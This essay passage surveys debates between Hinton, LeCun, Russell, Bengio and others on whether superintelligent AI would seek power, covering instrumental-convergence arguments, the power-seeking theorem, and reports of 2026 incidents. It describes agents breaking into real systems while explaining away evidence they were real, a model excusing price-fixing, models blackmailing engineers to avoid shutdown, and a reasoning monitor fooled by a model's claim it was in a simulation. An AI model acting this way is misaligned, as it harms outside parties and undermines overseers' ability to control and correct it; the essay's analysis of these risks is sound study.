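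Henry Farrell, Alison Gopnik, Cosma Shalizi and James Evans (2025) argue in *Large AI Models Are Cultural and Social Technologies* that language models, like writing, print, markets and bureaucracies, are ways for people to use information that other people have gathered. Like a language model, a national library contains more than anyone could learn, but people don't consider it more intelligent than its readers.

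This objection is a good answer to the claim about what chatbots know, since most of that knowledge came from people. It is weaker against the claim that digital systems will overtake people. Unlike a library, AI systems can write new proofs. They produced many in 2026, and developers can train later models on them. Genewein and colleagues describe this as a form of cultural evolution, in which proofs, programs and notes save later systems from repeating the work. They also accept the demand for a fairer comparison, and define superintelligence as a system that reliably outperforms tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on one problem with the technology of 2010.

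Neil Lawrence, a machine-learning professor at Cambridge, sees a benefit in the slowness of human communication. In *The Atomic Human* (2024), he compares how much a system can process internally with how much it can communicate. People think far more than they can say, so they must compress their thoughts into abstractions and model what their listeners already know. Someone who says "the bridge is out" relies on the listener to work out what that means for the journey. Lawrence argues that machines able to exchange everything may never need such abstractions and so may not develop them.

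Genewein and colleagues reply that training on human writing seems to give models human abstractions to some degree, though they leave open whether that is enough. Machines may also face the necessary pressure even without communicating with other systems, because a language model has to compress thousands of lifetimes of text into comparatively few weights. Designers could also restrict what copies send each other, and they already do so whenever they make agents communicate in text. Lawrence's argument gives a reason to expect machines to think differently from people, but does not show that they will think less well.

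### The cost of being alike

Muthukrishna and Henrich treat differences between people as a source of invention, and weight averaging removes differences between copies. Maxime Derex and Robert Boyd (2016) tested how much such differences might matter in *Partial Connectivity Increases Cultural Accumulation Within Groups*. Players of a computer game combined ingredients to make a remedy for a virus. Some were in groups whose members could all learn from one another, while others were in groups of the same size with only partial contact between members. The best remedies required combining the products of different lines of development.

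In the fully connected groups, players copied whoever was doing best and soon converged on similar solutions. The partly connected groups kept more variety, and some of them found complex remedies that no fully connected group produced. Copies of a model that average their weights after every update are about as connected as learners can be. But the game was designed to reward variety, and full connection may work better on problems with one obvious route to improvement.

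Even models from different companies are less varied than their number suggests. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Elliot Kim and colleagues compared more than 350 models using two public leaderboards and a résumé-screening task. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. Random choices among three wrong options would have matched a third of the time. Some of the agreement may come from questions with one especially tempting wrong answer. But more accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they had different designs and came from different companies. Asking a second strong model is therefore a weaker check than it appears.

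Models also show little variety on open-ended tasks. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Liwei Jiang and colleagues (2025) asked each of 25 models 50 times for a metaphor about time. Most of the 1,250 answers fell into two clusters, a large one in which time is a river and a smaller one in which it is a weaver.

Hinton's defenders can reply that a company need not keep its copies alike. It could train one group of copies on chemistry and another on law, give them different goals, or let several groups work in isolation for a month before comparing results. An engineer could easily imitate Derex and Boyd's partly connected groups by choosing which copies communicate and when. Genewein and colleagues expect that developers could put a specialist through many lifetimes of simulated experience and then run as many copies of it as the work required. They add that specialisation among today's AI agents is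 often superficial, with the same model given different instructions, and that such groups usually gain from working in parallel. They consider it an open question whether groups of near-identical models can achieve more than that.

Deliberately training specialists to differ would make it harder to pool what they learn, because averaging their weights is less likely to work the more those weights diverge. A company could keep a group of closely matched copies for tasks where pooling helps, and separate specialists for tasks that need different approaches. The specialists would have to share what they learn mainly through text or by training on one another's outputs. They would still read and write far faster than people, but they would lose the direct exchange of weights on which Hinton bases his ten-billion-fold advantage.

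## Whether greater ability brings dangerous goals

Hinton thinks people probably could not stop a superintelligence that wanted control, but that does not settle whether it would want control. LeCun expects machines to surpass people but denies that this would make them want to rule. In *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019), LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argue that people confuse intelligence with a wish to dominate because the two went together in human evolution. Among often violent primates, intelligence helped an animal gain rank, and rank helped it reproduce. But intelligence only supplies the means to a goal, and it "does not generate the drive for domination, any more than horns do". They argue that AI systems have no survival instinct because they did not evolve by natural selection, and that they serve whatever goals engineers give them.

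LeCun and Zador use other clever animals as evidence. Female Asian elephants live in close groups without a clear hierarchy, and orangutans live mostly alone. LeCun has since said flatly that orangutans show no domination behaviour, but the Scientific American essay mentions that male orangutans sometimes fight over females and that male elephants often fight for dominance. These examples support the claim that intelligence can exist without an urge to dominate. They are weaker evidence about a machine that has a task but no instincts. An orangutan that finds its own fruit has little to gain from ruling other orangutans, while a system told to make as much money as possible might gain a great deal from power.

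### The coffee robot

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, argued this point in an online debate about the essay, preserved in *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*. He imagined a robot whose only reward comes from fetching coffee. A person nearby might switch it off, and the robot has a button that switches off the person. However small the chance of interference, the best plan for getting the coffee includes pressing the button. The robot needs no hatred or survival instinct to do this, because staying on is an instrumental goal, one that helps it achieve another goal.

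LeCun replied that the robot loses its reason to stay on once it has delivered the coffee. He also said that designers would have to be "unbelievably stupid" to give a very powerful machine an open-ended goal without safeguards, and compared this to building cars without brakes. If the safeguards proved inadequate, he argued, engineers could change the goal. Zador added that attacking people is risky for any robot that is not all-powerful, because people will fight back, and that an all-powerful robot would have countless other ways to protect its off switch. Russell answered that a robot nobody can switch off is one of the things he wants to prevent.

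The best example in the exchange came from LeCun, who then worked at Facebook. He said the company had stopped selecting content to maximise clicks, and had later stopped using time spent in the app as a criterion. Russell cited this as a case of capable engineers giving a powerful system the wrong objective. It also supports LeCun, since the company noticed the problem and changed the objective. The two sides disagree about whether people could still make such a correction if the system could resist it. Bengio suggested that they also differ in how much risk they accept, and that LeCun and Zador might be satisfied with a 99.9 per cent chance of solving the problem, while Russell would not be.

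### Counting goals

A simple example shows why Russell's point might apply to many goals besides fetching coffee. Suppose a system can bring about four outcomes, and each is equally likely to be its goal. Three require it to stay on, and the fourth is being switched off. Three of the four possible goals therefore give it a reason to stay on, even though none of them is survival itself.

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) proved a general version. The proof takes any assignment of values to outcomes, rearranges the values among the outcomes in every possible way, and counts how many rearrangements favour each choice. Suppose a system values being off at 3 and the other three outcomes at 2, 1 and 0, so it would switch itself off. These values can be arranged in 24 ways, and only six give "off" the highest value. The other 18 favour staying on. In outline,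 the theorem is that if one choice keeps open a matching copy of every option another choice offers, at least as many rearrangements favour the first choice as favour the second.

Turner and colleagues define power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals, and measure it by how well a system could do from a given position, averaged over many possible goals. If the value of each outcome is a random number between 0 and 1, a system can expect a value of 1/2 when only one outcome is available, 2/3 when it can choose between two, and 3/4 when it can choose among three. In the toy case, staying on therefore gives the system more power (3/4) than switching off (1/2).

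The theorem applies to systems that act optimally in environments with a finite number of states. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) cites later proofs that cover some imperfect systems and systems that form goals during training. Turner and colleagues only conjecture the further step from avoiding shutdown to taking resources at other people's expense.

### Goals that come from training

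Engineers do not pick a system's goals at random. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers usually try to specify good goals, but say it may be hard to find ones that don't reward harmful power-seeking. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that we can therefore learn little about how a trained system will behave by counting rearranged goals. He imagines choosing between helping an old lady across the street and robbing her. He would rob her if the values he places on the two outcomes were swapped, but that does not mean he came close to being a robber. If blackmail and murder are added to his options, most rearrangements of his values would make him a criminal, yet he is no more likely to commit a crime.

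Thorstad also shows that the count depends on how someone divides up the outcomes. Suppose engineers replace the single "off" state in the toy case with ten harmless states, such as counting different kinds of sheep, none of which the system can leave once it enters. Ten of the 13 possible favourites now involve giving up control. By the same reasoning that led to the conclusion that most systems will resist shutdown, most would now give up control willingly. A sensible system might regard all ten states as much the same, but in that case the number of states was a poor guide to its behaviour in the original example too.

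Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, calls the doubt about random goals fair but sets it aside. Even assuming a superintelligence's desires are random, he finds only modest tendencies to leave less to chance, to keep its present desires, and to prefer choices that allow more choices later. He finds no general tendency to seek survival or resources. For example, a system whose only desire is to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible would be foolish to stop and collect resources on the way. In the toy case, staying on happens to keep more choices open, but in other situations it may not.

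Even when power would be useful to a system, it may have stronger reasons not to seek it. Thorstad has plenty of uses for money but would not rob a bank, even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. Similarly, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne point out that countries can seek power without trying to wipe out every rival. Anyone who predicts a catastrophe on these grounds has to show that AI systems would go as far as disempowering humanity to gain power.

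Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, defends part of the original idea. He finds that power is useful for most possible goals, but that this often fails to predict what a system will do, because it may be impossible to tell which of two options gives the system more power without knowing its goals. The prediction is more informative for systems with a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power. This weakens LeCun's separation of ability from danger. Zador's robot leaves people alone partly because they can fight back, and greater ability could remove that reason even if it didn't create a motive to take control. Gallow would object that what counts as a drawback depends on what the system wants, so even this argument assumes something about its desires.

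Hinton's version starts with the goals people give AI systems, rather than random goals. In an August 2026 interview reported by the Chinese news site ifeng, he imagined asking a chatbot to reduce the carbon dioxide in the atmosphere. The chatbot might work out that the best way is to get rid of people. Ma (2026), in *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end*, quotes him as saying that AI systems' main concern at present "is to achieve whatever goal you give them", not human well-being.

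Thorstad replies to such examples that language models already understand what people leave unsaid. He asked GPT-4o, by then an old model, to imagine that it was a superintelligence whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. When he asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research, it refused and gave sensible moral reasons. But Bengio points out that a system can understand what people want without doing it. Anthropic reports, for example, that its model Claude Fable 5 found excuses for fixing prices in a business simulation, although it had previously called the practice unethical. A good answer to a moral question is therefore weak evidence of what a model will do during a long task.

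### The break-ins of 2026

In 2026, AI agents from several companies broke into computer systems outside the tests they were supposed to be working on. LeCun blamed the people who ran the tests. He told Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, that the agents were "doing exactly what they've been asked to do". He called the isolated environments meant to contain them leaky and badly designed, and said the incidents were "totally preventable".

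Anthropic published a different assessment in September, covering four incidents with its own models. The instructions for each test said that the model had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it. In July, Anthropic had described the first three incidents as closer to operational failures, much as LeCun does. After further investigation, it concluded that the models had also behaved badly, because they tended to explain away signs that the systems they were attacking were real and were willing to risk harm to complete a task.

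To test this, Anthropic's researchers restarted the most serious run from various points and gave the model clearer evidence that it was not in a simulation. It carried on until the evidence was unambiguous. In another incident, the model recognised that its target was a real company but assumed, almost without question, that it had permission to attack.

LeCun's explanation accounts for how the models reached real systems, and Anthropic agrees that proper isolation would have prevented the incidents. But the explanation does not account for why models behaved differently in the same environment. In a simulated version of one test, the model behind the most serious incident was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, compared with about 30 per cent for two newer models. Anthropic thinks changes in training may explain part of the improvement, but is cautious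 about the comparison because the models were in fact in a simulation. Still, the newer models' lower rate is evidence against the idea that models must become more reckless as they improve.

Neither explanation involves a drive to dominate. Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned exercises, no coordination with other agents and no attempts to hide what the models had done. In some cases the models tried to stop the task, which would be odd behaviour for systems determined to keep running. However, Russell's argument never required a drive to dominate. In the most serious incident, the model went to great lengths to get access it needed for its exercise, pursuing this instrumental goal with too little concern for anyone else.

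In Digital Watch's *Are we creating alien beings?*, Hinton cites an apparent case of self-preservation, in which language models tried to blackmail engineers to avoid being shut down. This happened in tests where researchers had supplied both the threat of shutdown and the material for blackmail. The tests show that models can act this way, but not how often they would in ordinary use.

### Misuse and defence

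People could also use AI to do great harm without the AI having any hostile goals. Marcus's position is hard to understand without this distinction. Shortly after Hinton left Google, Marcus wrote in *AI risks, short-term and long* (2023) that he and Hinton still disagreed about technical details but now agreed that AI posed serious risks in both the short and long term. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (2026), Marcus rejected a former AI company employee's warning that humanity might not survive the next five years.

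Marcus does not believe that machines are trying to take over, or will be soon, though he presumes that superintelligence will come eventually. He says he has never seen a careful explanation of how a superintelligence that wanted to kill everyone would do it. He worries more about the harm AI already does and about the growing power of the companies that make it. In his view, talk of extinction has added to that power by attracting investment to those companies. He and Hinton agree that AI is dangerous, but disagree about how likely extinction is and how soon it could happen.

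Bengio's risk formula multiplies three probabilities: that superhuman AI becomes affordable (*P_A*), that deliberate misuse (*P_B*), misalignment (*P_C*) or both follow, and that defences fail (1 − *P_D*). The values below are illustrations, not forecasts.

| Case | *P_A* | *P_B* | *P_C* | *P_D* | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 7.6% |
| Misuse and misalignment both much less likely | 0.8 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.5 | 0.8% |
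| No misalignment | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.5 | 4.0% |
| Superhuman AI certain | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 9.5% |
| Weaker defences | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 12.2% |

Even if LeCun is entirely right that AI will not acquire dangerous goals, more than half of the original risk remains, because people could still misuse AI. The advantages of digital intelligence mainly affect *P_A*, but making superhuman AI certain raises the risk only from 7.6 to 9.5 per cent. Those advantages may matter more for defence. Bengio lists the ease of copying software among the reasons people might struggle to switch off a dangerous system, and lowering *P_D* from 0.5 to 0.2 raises the risk to 12.2 per cent.

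Copying could also help people defend against a rogue system, since they would have other AI systems on their side. In the 2019 debate, LeCun argued that a machine built only to stop a rogue superintelligence would win every time if it had similar computing resources, because specialised machines beat general ones. Bengio agrees that friendly AI systems could help, but says that someone first has to make them safe and that they would need roughly the same ability as the rogue system. He worries most about a discovery that suddenly puts one system far ahead of all the others.

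Bengio (2025), in *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution*, proposes defensive AI systems designed to understand the world without pursuing goals in it. These systems could monitor AI agents and act as guardrails. The plan depends on LeCun's premise that intelligence does not require a will of its own. But Bengio warns that it would be easy to write a program that used such a system to plan and act, as Auto-GPT did with ChatGPT in 2023.

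Anthropic found that its new live AI monitors, which can block an action before it happens, reliably caught the kinds of behaviour seen in the 2026 incidents. A second set of monitors, which reviews a model's written reasoning afterwards, would have missed the most serious case. The model had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation, and the monitor treated that claim as true.
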